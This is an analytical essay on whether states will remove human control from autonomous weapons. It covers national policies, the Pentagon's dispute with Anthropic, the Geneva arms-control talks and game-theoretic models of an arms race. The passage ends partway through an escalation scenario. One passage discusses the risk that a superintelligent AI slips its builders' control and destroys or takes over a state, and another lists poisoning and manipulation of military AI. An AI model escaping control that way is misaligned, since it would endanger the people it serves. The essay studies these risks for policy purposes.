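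Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the principles. The principles are separate from Directive 3000.09 and have less force. The director of the review stressed that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. Officials can apparently neglect such a promise without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

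The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned forces quickly, which does not by itself require removing human control.

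Congress must authorise a new combatant command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support there looks weak. According to the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law. If the command opens, the armed forces will have officers whose careers depend on autonomous warfare and who will take part in later arguments about how much human control it needs.

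### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also promise restraint. The Pentagon uses Anthropic's AI on classified networks, but the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February, then took steps against the company that Liang describes as unprecedented coercion of a leading American technology firm.

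Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards. That inference is plausible, but the dispute was also about who sets the limits. A government can reasonably object to a supplier being able to switch off a system in the middle of a war. NSPM-11 addresses this objection with an instruction to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which soldiers depend.

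Even so, "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than Anthropic's, because the law of war has no general rule that a person must approve each strike. Anthropic's limit might not be permanent either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a more reliable model could remove that objection.

NSPM-11 made such refusals riskier for the whole industry. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. A supplier can still delay removal if its model is much better than the alternatives, but the memorandum also directs agencies to buy from several suppliers,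 which weakens that leverage.

### Britain and Ukraine

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American "appropriate", this phrase is broad. Involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. In the policy's example, a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire before any sailor could react.

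The British government began to revisit its approach in 2026, and ministers have referred to what adversaries might do. A British targeting plan has been described as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Taken literally, this reverses the usual presumption by requiring someone to justify involving a person rather than leaving one out. But the phrase could also describe a system in which software sorts the data and a person approves every strike. The government later gave Parliament an assurance on the subject, which has some force because ministers who mislead Parliament risk their jobs. However, a later government can openly change the policy without misleading anyone.

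Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people is clearer than standards such as "appropriate" or "context-appropriate". But it may not cover a drone that attacks vehicles such as trucks by itself, even though they usually have drivers. The tests in Crimea and the talks with arms companies about looser rules suggest that the government may also relax the ban.

At the November talks in Geneva, however, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account based on The Guardian's reporting. Ukraine has much to gain from autonomy, but it may want to limit Russia's weapons or keep the goodwill of its European backers. It also gave up little by supporting a protocol while Russia was certain to object.

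### Russia and China

Russia has promised the least. It accepts in general terms that people should control weapons, but says each state should choose the forms and methods of control. In May 2023, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Russian diplomat told a UN debate that many delegations gave priority to human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". If Russia did send the Zaporizhzhia drone without a link, it may have broken the law of war, but it would be hard to show that it broke a promise about human control.

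China's position sounds stricter, because it has said for years that it favours a ban. The weapons it would ban are very unusual, though. In a paper for the CCW talks in 2018, China listed five characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

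A weapon with only four of these traits falls outside the definition. The Zaporizhzhia drone was lethal and arguably indiscriminate, and it had no antenna, so nobody could intervene or call it back. But nothing suggests that it taught itself new abilities, so China's ban would not cover it. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that changes in ways its makers cannot foresee, so China could accept such a ban and give up almost nothing.

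That makes China's recent diplomacy hard to interpret. Antena 3 lists China among the countries that supported a protocol in November or were ready for one. It also reports an American statement that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. Both leaders may see a common interest in human control. But their talks create no obligation, and Chinese support for a protocol would mean much more if it extended to weapons China's armed forces want.

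### Declarations and votes

Governments have also made promises jointly. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce non-binding declarations. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 governments at the February 2026 summit in Spain signed its declaration. CIGI names China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the military powers that refused. A separate political declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, had 58 endorsements by November 2024.

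Falling support for voluntary principles is a bad sign, because endorsing them requires so little of a state. If the countries that dropped out had adopted stricter rules at home, it would be more convincing to argue that governments are taking the texts more seriously and no longer sign what they don't intend to follow.

The UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons every year. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Such resolutions show what most governments want, but they are not binding. Governments can also easily change position. The United States voted for the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, then against the 2025 one after a change of president.

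### What the Geneva conference agreed

The CCW talks could produce binding law in the form of a new protocol. The text that government experts adopted in September 2026 contains elements for such an instrument. On the last day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian resistance might prevent agreement. The experts reached consensus by leaving open whether the instrument would have legal force, as *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains.

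That question went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, held from 16 to 20 November. Campaigners called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, formally proposed starting treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

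The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. It gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, which Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* (2026) summarises from Newsweek. It argued that existing law already applies to these weapons and that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. It also warned that a treaty would leave states under different rules, since it would bind only those that ratified it.

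The last point is the strongest, because the state most tempted to remove human control is also the least likely to ratify a treaty. Speed is also a risk, because a government that can update a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly.

Israel had also signalled opposition to binding rules before the conference, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). But Russia obstructed the talks most, stalling from the first day until shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept.

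Sources disagree about what the middle powers want. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. WGCU counts France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. But Antena 3 also describes the European and NATO states as supporting a protocol or being open to one. Perhaps these governments would accept a binding protocol if everyone else did but would not push for one.

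Support for new rules shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific:

| What the states supported | Number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A UN committee's call to negotiate an instrument | 163 | A News |
| A legally binding instrument | 130 | Stop Killer Robots, in Vesti.bg |
| Moving on to negotiations | More than 70 | Stop Killer Robots, in Vesti.bg |
| A strict timetable for binding rules | At least 50 | WGCU |
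| A formal proposal to launch treaty negotiations | 7 | NetNewsLedger |

The counts come from different organisations and are not strictly comparable. Many more than seven states would have accepted the formal proposal, since a few governments usually draft a text on behalf of others. Some of the 163 are not among the 128 parties to the CCW. Still, citing the largest number as support for a treaty overstates how many governments have pressed for one.

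The conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that participants chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". He expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

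States have therefore committed to take part in drafting, but not to adopt the result or make it binding. In the meantime, they can go on developing, buying and using autonomous weapons. Any of the 128 parties can still block the instrument at the end. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Both assessments are fair. The experts' previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and drafting one goes further. But the states that resisted binding rules in November keep their veto, and two years of drafting may not change their minds. The 163 states could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single country could block it, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

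### Standards that come from practice

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies human control in warfare, thinks that the texts diplomats negotiate matter less than they seem to. She argues that expectations about proper conduct grow out of what armed forces routinely do when they design weapons, train crews and fight. A way of working starts as a practical solution, spreads, and comes to look normal. Governments may then treat it as acceptable without having debated it.

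Bode's main example is air defence. Over several decades, navies and armies automated the search for incoming missiles, then the tracking, and then the firing. Crews supervised systems that they did not fully understand and had only seconds to overrule. States kept using these weapons without any conference deciding that this was enough human control. When states began to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN, many wanted definitions that left existing systems out. Bode argues that these systems had already lowered the standard by which people would judge later weapons.

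In its working paper of November 2026, for example, the United States cites state practice as evidence that autonomous functions can help armed forces obey the law and reduce the risk to civilians. Governments that have used such weapons for years can thus present their own use as a reason not to restrict them. The campaign against Iran could similarly affect how long people spend on each target. If staffs that approved more than a thousand targets in a few days come to see that pace as normal, later officers may plan for it, even though no government announced it as a standard.

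Practice can also strengthen restraint. For decades states mostly let weapons fire automatically only at missiles, aircraft and radars, which may be part of why an attack on people without human approval still causes alarm. Declarations sometimes change practice too. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but over time stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpile. Bode's argument is most persuasive where texts are vague. A phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no fixed meaning, so the people who write training manuals and decide how many analysts to employ largely determine it.

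It is harder to tell when a state has broken a promise of appropriate judgement than a promise to forbid all unapproved strikes. A single unapproved strike would break the second promise, but a state that promised appropriate judgement can shorten each review from an hour to a minute without ever breaking its word.

### How easily states could withdraw each promise

The promises fall into three groups, depending on what it would take to end them.

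| Kind of promise | Examples | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The law of war's rules on distinguishing civilians, verifying targets and limiting harm | A change in the law itself |
| Binding | US laws that make the Pentagon report waivers and changes to Directive 3000.09 | A vote in Congress |
| Conditional on rivals' conduct | American restraint in developing and adopting fully autonomous weapons | Evidence, or fear, that rivals are building them |
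| Revocable at will | Directive 3000.09, Britain's 2022 policy, Ukraine's rule on targeting people | A decision by the government concerned |
| Revocable at will | REAIM texts, the 2023 political declaration, votes in the General Assembly | A refusal to sign or a different vote next time |

The binding promises are the firmest, but none of them requires a human in the loop. The American reporting laws require the Pentagon to inform Congress but don't restrict which weapons it fields. The rules that deal most directly with human control are the easiest to change. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and a successor could replace it without asking Congress or any ally.

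A promise can constrain a government even if the government can revoke it. Officers follow directives, lawyers cite them, and a government that scraps one may have to explain itself to voters and allies. Directive 3000.09 has stayed in place under three presidents. But keeping it has required giving up little so far, because machines were seldom good enough to make removing human control attractive. Its survival is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once they are good enough.

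The conditional promises depend on what a government believes about its rivals. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior American officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors choose to do so. The United States could abandon this kind of restraint because its officials think a rival might field such a weapon, even if none has. Officials cannot easily check, because the difference between a fully autonomous weapon and one under human control may lie in software, which satellites cannot photograph.

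## Why might one state's removal of humans lead its rivals to do the same?

American officials who say that a rival's weapons might compel them to build fully autonomous ones are describing a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. Germany therefore had reason to fear it, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British government concluded that this fleet could only be a weapon against Britain.

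States could give up human control in the same way. Suppose a state removes the human from its drones only because jamming keeps cutting their links. Its neighbour now faces drones that can hunt without an operator, and has to plan for what they could do as well as for their stated purpose. No authority above the two governments can enforce a promise between them. Even a neighbour that trusts the present government may worry about the next one, since leaders cannot bind their successors.

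### Two payoff tables

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that competition in war pushes armed forces to take people out of the loop, even if they don't necessarily want to. The strength of this pressure depends on how each government ranks four outcomes.

In the tables below, states A and B each decide whether to keep or remove the human for some class of strikes. The payoffs are invented and cover everything a government cares about, including battlefield results, accidents, cost and reputation. A's payoff comes first.

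| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps humans | B removes humans |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A removes humans | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The choice can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma between two rival states, A and B, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If B keeps humans in control of its military AI, A gets 5 by removing its own and 3 by keeping them. If B removes them, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping them. A therefore removes its humans whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had kept humans in control.

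The philosopher Rousseau described a different problem, the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who runs after a passing rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the others with nothing.

| Stag hunt | B keeps humans | B removes humans |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A removes humans | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A has no wish to remove humans while B keeps them, because 4 is better than 3. It would do so only for fear of getting 0. If A thinks that B will keep humans with probability p, keeping its own is worth 4p and removing them is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Keeping is at least as good when

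4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 2/3.

A government that was 60 per cent confident in its rival would thus remove its humans, even if both governments preferred mutual restraint.

Which table is more accurate depends largely on what a state would do with a military advantage. A government content with its borders gains little from being stronger than a rival it doesn't intend to attack, and it would still have to answer for accidents and face its allies' protests. But a government at war can use additional hits to gain ground or save soldiers. With the same drones, Russia and Ukraine could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while two powers at peace are in a stag hunt.

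Cooperation in a stag hunt becomes harder as the number of players grows. Suppose A has nine rivals, and A would get a payoff of 0 if it kept its humans while any one of them removed theirs. If A is 95 per cent confident that each rival will keep its humans, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that all nine do so is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. That is below the roughly 67 per cent A needs to keep its own. With only two rivals, A needs about 82 per cent confidence in each.

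### Doubt about which game it is

Even in a stag hunt, two states may fail to hold back if they aren't quite sure they are in one. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two states that each form a slightly inaccurate estimate of whether military technology favours attack or defence. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if it favours attack and a stag hunt if it favours defence.

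A state whose estimate clearly favours attack knows it is in a prisoner's dilemma and removes its humans. A state whose estimate is slightly more favourable to defence thinks there is an even chance that its rival's estimate is worse than its own, because errors are equally likely in either direction. A rival with a worse estimate will remove its humans, so the state can be at most 50 per cent confident that its rival will keep them. With the payoffs above, it needs to be 67 per cent confident to keep its own, so it removes them too. The same reasoning then applies to a state with a slightly better estimate, and so on, until even two states that are certain they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other knows it, both remove their humans.

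Real officials don't follow such a chain of reasoning to its end, and Acharya and Ramsay offer it as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their rivals see them. The chain continues only because, under the assumed payoffs, a state needs to be more than 50 per cent confident of its rival's restraint to show restraint itself. If 40 per cent were enough, a state that thought its rival equally likely to have a better or a worse estimate could still keep humans in control.

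### What repetition adds

Rivals face the choice in the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, so a government that removes its humans now can lose the other's future restraint. Suppose they choose every year, and each keeps humans as long as the other does but removes them for good once it discovers that the other has removed its own.

Let T be the yearly payoff for removing humans alone, R the payoff for mutual restraint and P the payoff for mutual removal. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. It is low for a government that expects to fall soon. If the rival needs k years to detect a removal, the state that removes its humans collects T for k years and P in every year after that. Adding up the discounted payoffs and multiplying by 1 − δ shows that restraint is at least as good when

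R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which rearranges to δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so a government must value a payoff on the day of discovery at least half as much as a payoff today, however long discovery takes. This condition is easy to meet if discovery comes within a year and much harder if it takes ten.

This assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If one side wins the war before its rival can respond, it goes unpunished and keeps collecting T. Let d be the chance of this. The condition then becomes (1 − d)δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and the last column of the table shows what it requires when d is 40 per cent.

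| Years until the rival finds out (k) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint if removal cannot decide a war | Lowest δ if removal has a 40 per cent chance of deciding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Once d passes one half, even a government that cares about the future as much as the present will remove human control over its military AI. Autonomous drones have not come close to deciding the war in Ukraine. The risk is more serious at the start of a war, when a surprise attack on many air-defence vehicles at once could make later operations possible.

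Governments can also misjudge d. Most European leaders before 1914 thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so each side hurried to mobilise before the other. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of attacking. A government that wrongly believes autonomous weapons can win a war in a week will act the same way it would if they could.

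Two states could reduce the risk by dividing a large bargain into small ones. They could first promise to keep humans in control of one class of weapon, such as drones that attack people, and add others later. Each state would then lose little if the other cheated, and would gain less from cheating once than from years of further cooperation. But this takes time, and two governments that expect a war soon may not think they have enough.

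### When copying is not the best reply

The tables give each state only two moves. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. The tables leave out an important move, which is to keep humans in control and spend money on defeating the rival's machines.

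In the stag hunt, a state that keeps its humans while its rival removes them gets a payoff of 0. Suppose good countermeasures raise that payoff to x. The probability that the rival will also keep its humans then has to be at least (2 − x)/(3 − x), rather than 2/3, for the state to keep its own. That is 50 per cent if x is 1 and about 33 per cent if x is 1.5. Once x reaches 2, the state can keep its humans without trusting its rival at all.

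As in the prisoner's dilemma, a state with good countermeasures would like to remove its humans while its rival keeps them. But if being the only side to keep humans is worth more than 1, the payoff when both sides remove them, its best reply to a rival's removal is to keep its own. The game is then Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and one state's removal of humans would make its rivals less likely to copy it.

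This would require countermeasures that work against autonomy in particular. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several, including corrupting the data the software learns from, feeding it misleading inputs and manipulating its behaviour. ARI argues that these can turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a weakness. A possible example occurred on 7 May 2026, when two Ukrainian drones on their way to a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports a theory, which the Latvian military discussed, that Russian jamming confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. Ukraine blamed Russian interference but did not confirm that explanation.

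Copying or countering an enemy's technology brings no lasting advantage in Ukraine. According to CityNews' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026), a French parliamentary committee found that countermeasures to new technology there take an average of six weeks to develop. Ukrainian forces learned to detect Russian drones by their sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians then flew the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range.

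If removing humans also brought an advantage of only six weeks, a rival could wait while it looked for a countermeasure. Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma, and that states which can survive being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. But the six-week average covers all kinds of technology. Jamming is the standard defence against remotely piloted drones, and much of it is useless against a drone that needs no link. Replacing that defence may take longer than adjusting a gun.

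Some of the replacements also work better without human approval. CityNews describes an August demonstration in which an interceptor that can reach 350 kilometres an hour destroyed another drone over a Latvian field. If dozens of drones attack together, a defender may want such interceptors to fire by themselves. Removing human approval from interceptors would threaten a rival much less than removing it from drones that hunt soldiers. Jervis argues that the security dilemma almost disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without frightening its neighbours.

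Offensive and defensive weapons are seldom easy to tell apart. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive. Autonomy makes the distinction even harder to draw, because a software change may be enough to redirect an interceptor to ground targets.

### Moving before the rival does

Rivals cannot react to a state's removal of human control if they don't discover it, so secrecy might slow the spread of autonomous weapons. But secrecy also means that a government that sees no sign of these weapons learns little about whether its rivals have them.

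Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B has secretly removed its humans, and a year passes without any evidence of it. If A's intelligence services had an 80 per cent chance of discovering a removal, A's suspicion should fall to about 12 per cent. If they had only a 20 per cent chance, it should fall only to about 35 per cent. In the stag hunt above, A removes its own humans once its suspicion exceeds 33 per cent. A would therefore keep its humans in the first case and remove them in the second, even if B had kept its own in both.

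British and American statements partly fit this pattern. The published extracts of the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 refer to adversaries' progress in AI but don't mention a particular weapon they have used. In late May Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, relied on a prediction when he told the Financial Times that Britain needs the ability to take the human out of the loop "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Both statements came before the Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July.

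The Pentagon also used hypothetical cases in its dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said he had presented the company with scenarios that included a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. By his account, carried by SecurityWeek in March, Anthropic offered an exception for each, but he refused because he could not predict every use the Pentagon might have for AI over the next 20 years. That argument had little to do with what any rival was doing at the time.

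Other officials do cite what they have seen. The Financial Times reports that a senior British military official said in a lecture in December 2025 that machines were already hunting humans in Ukraine. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026) quotes General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking American officer, who said in September that US forces "have to assume" autonomous systems will hunt them. Caine's evidence from Ukraine was drones that use computer vision to keep flying towards a target after their link fails. This is terminal guidance, and a person may still have chosen the target. Caine was therefore preparing for more autonomy than his example established. That is prudent for a general, but it could look threatening to Moscow or Beijing. Ministers and generals also see secret intelligence, so their predictions may rest on better evidence than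 they can publish.

Neither government has announced that it will remove humans from decisions to attack people. Carns asked for the ability to do so and insisted this was consistent with existing policy. Such preparation shortens a state's breakout time, which is how long it would need to remove humans from these decisions. A state that can follow a rival within weeks has less reason to move first. However, its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has only prepared to remove humans or has already done so.

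The Zaporizhzhia strike does not seem to have quickly led Britain to remove humans from its own weapons. Five months later, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must still provide for human involvement, as UA.News reported in December in *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. This is limited evidence against rapid imitation, because five months is a short time and Britain's policy is vague enough to permit a good deal of autonomy without any announcement. Pollard also gave reasons for wanting autonomous weapons, such as reducing the risk to soldiers and operating where an enemy denies access. Those reasons would hold even if every rival kept humans in control, so if Britain later removed them, it would not necessarily be imitating a rival.

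Pressure can also spread between allies. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that other NATO countries are debating whether to relax their limits. An ally that loosens its rules does not threaten these countries, but it makes a similar change easier for their governments to defend at home.

### The case that restraint is attainable

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that states can restrain each other even when the potential military gain is enormous. They consider superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Like advocates of a race to build it, they start by assuming that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage over all the others.

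Three dangers follow from that assumption. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the engineers lose control of a system that can defeat a superpower, the system can also destroy the state that built it. If they keep control, the few people in charge may be able to overthrow their own government. A state that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

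Katzke and Futerman therefore see a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is rational when 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), or p ≥ 1/9. A government would need to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, so even mediocre inspections might be enough. Such a low threshold would also stop the chain of doubt that Acharya and Ramsay describe.

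Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are illustrative, and their conclusion depends on the assumption that governments recognise the dangers. They themselves describe a case in which a government rationally decides to build superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it does, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers just as bad. Only an agreement that made China less likely to build it would change the government's mind.

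Little of this applies to drones. A malfunctioning drone may kill friendly soldiers or civilians, but it won't destroy the state that launched it, so mutual restraint is unlikely to be worth ten times as much as mutual removal. Katzke and Futerman don't claim otherwise. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's civilian and military uses look nearly the same, and they leave military drones to separate agreements. Their reasoning fits better where an error could destroy a state, as with the launch of nuclear weapons.

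### Does talk of a race create one?

In a stag hunt, each player holds back only while confident that the others will too, and a careless speech can destroy that confidence. This is the basis of the claim that people who warn of a race help to start it. Jervis uses Rousseau's hunters to explain how this happens. If one hunter says aloud that another may leave his post, the rest fear that the speaker will leave first. That fear makes them more likely to leave, which gives the speaker a good reason to go.

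A small loss of confidence can be enough to make removal a government's better choice. Suppose two governments are each 70 per cent confident that the other will keep human control, just above the two-thirds they need to keep their own. A minister in one government then gives a speech about ruthless adversaries, and the other government concludes that the minister is preparing the public for removal. If its confidence drops to 60 per cent, it now does better by removing human control, even though neither government wanted to do so before the speech.

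Talk of a race can also keep officials from considering restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which strongly biased the analysis. Carns's argument also leaves out the case in which every state holds back. It compares only a Britain that can remove human control with a Britain that cannot, both facing enemies who have already removed it.

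Filler warns in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that the sense of competition with China makes hesitation look like a liability, so armed forces may field systems before they understand their limits. Rivals will then respond to the weapons and budgets, regardless of what officials said in speeches. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) puts Britain's planned spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. Much of that could pay for drones that keep a human in the loop, but it is easier for a foreign intelligence service to track the spending than to inspect the software and confirm this.

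The claim is plausible only in a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma each state does better by removing its humans, whatever anyone says. Talk may be ineffective in a stag hunt too. Acharya and Ramsay found many situations in which communication does not help the two states cooperate. With the payoffs above, a state that has decided to remove its humans gets 3 if its rival keeps its own and 2 if the rival removes them too. Such a state gains by sounding reassuring, so its rival has little reason to believe it.

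Warnings can also be accurate. British leaders in the 1930s believed that Hitler wanted only to settle limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. Jervis uses their mistake to show that a government can worry too much about provoking others. After Zaporizhzhia, a minister who says that Russia will send weapons without operators has good evidence for it. The claim that China will do the same because Russia did is harder to justify. It is difficult to measure whether such statements speed up the removal of humans, because speeches and weapons orders often respond to the same news.

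### Telling the two games apart

A state that fears its rival removes human control over its military AI in both games, so removal during a crisis reveals little about which game it is playing. Its behavior differs between the games when it has reason to trust its rival.

| Evidence | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| A state is confident that its rival keeps humans | It removes its own anyway | It keeps them |
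| A rival pauses its tests and admits inspectors | It uses the pause to get ahead | It pauses too |
| Internal papers explain why officials want removal | They stress hits, jamming and a shortage of pilots | They stress what the rival may do |
| A force without humans fights one that has kept them in realistic trials | The gain exceeds the cost of errors and protests | The cost exceeds the gain |

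The little evidence available suggests that Russia is in a prisoner's dilemma with Ukraine. Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous final-stage attacks on people, yet Russia appears to have sent drones with no link to an operator. Russian commanders may have doubted the ban, though, given Ukraine's own test near Bakhmut two years earlier. They also had a reason to use such drones whether or not Ukraine held back, because a drone without a link is immune to radio jamming.

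There is less evidence for the United States and China, since they are not fighting each other. American officials tend to justify autonomy by pointing to what adversaries may do, as one would expect in a stag hunt. But public statements are poor evidence of motive, because autonomy is easier to defend as a response to rivals than as something the United States wants anyway. Private planning documents would be more useful, especially any that considered what the United States should do if China verifiably held back.

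In both tables, mutual restraint is better than mutual removal, so a state in either game should welcome an agreement that reliably made its rivals comply. American and Russian resistance to binding rules in Geneva therefore doesn't show that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

A government that refuses a treaty against removing humans probably doubts that anyone could enforce it, or would rather see every state remove its humans than none. The United States has objected that a treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, which suggests doubts about enforcement that better inspections might reduce. Russia has promised so little and lost so many soldiers that it may prefer a world without the restriction. If so, more trust would not change its choice, and rivals would need to use countermeasures or penalties to reduce what it gains by removing humans.

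A large power could learn more about its rival's incentives by holding back first. It might announce that for two years it will not field drones that choose human targets by themselves, and let outsiders watch some of its tests, while keeping its countermeasures ready. A rival in a stag hunt would have reason to follow, while a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would try to get ahead. The experiment would suit a state with wide oceans or strong defences, which could survive if its rival got ahead, but Ukraine could not take that risk.

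## Would all states be worse off if every side removed humans?

Both payoff tables are based on the assumption that two rivals do better if both keep human control than if both remove it. This would give even a ruthless government a selfish reason to want an agreement. If the assumption is false, the only reasons for restraint are legal and moral.

Much of what one state gains by removing humans disappears when its rivals do the same. If both sides have drones that can find targets despite jamming, neither has an advantage. A few benefits remain, such as needing fewer pilots, but both sides also make grave errors more often as long as machines are less reliable than people. Two automated forces could also start or widen a war before any person understood what was happening. Whether all states would be worse off depends largely on how serious that danger is.

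### How a fight could grow before anyone stops it

Suppose the navies of states A and B patrol the same strait with armed, uncrewed boats that can fire without human approval. Neither government wants a war.

1. Sunlight glints off a wave, and the software on one of A's boats classifies it as the flash of a missile launch.
2. The boat fires at the nearest of B's boats.
3. B's boats have orders to return fire if any of them comes under attack, and several do.
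4. A's boats now detect a real attack. They pass the positions of B's vessels to drones overhead, which hit a crewed frigate.
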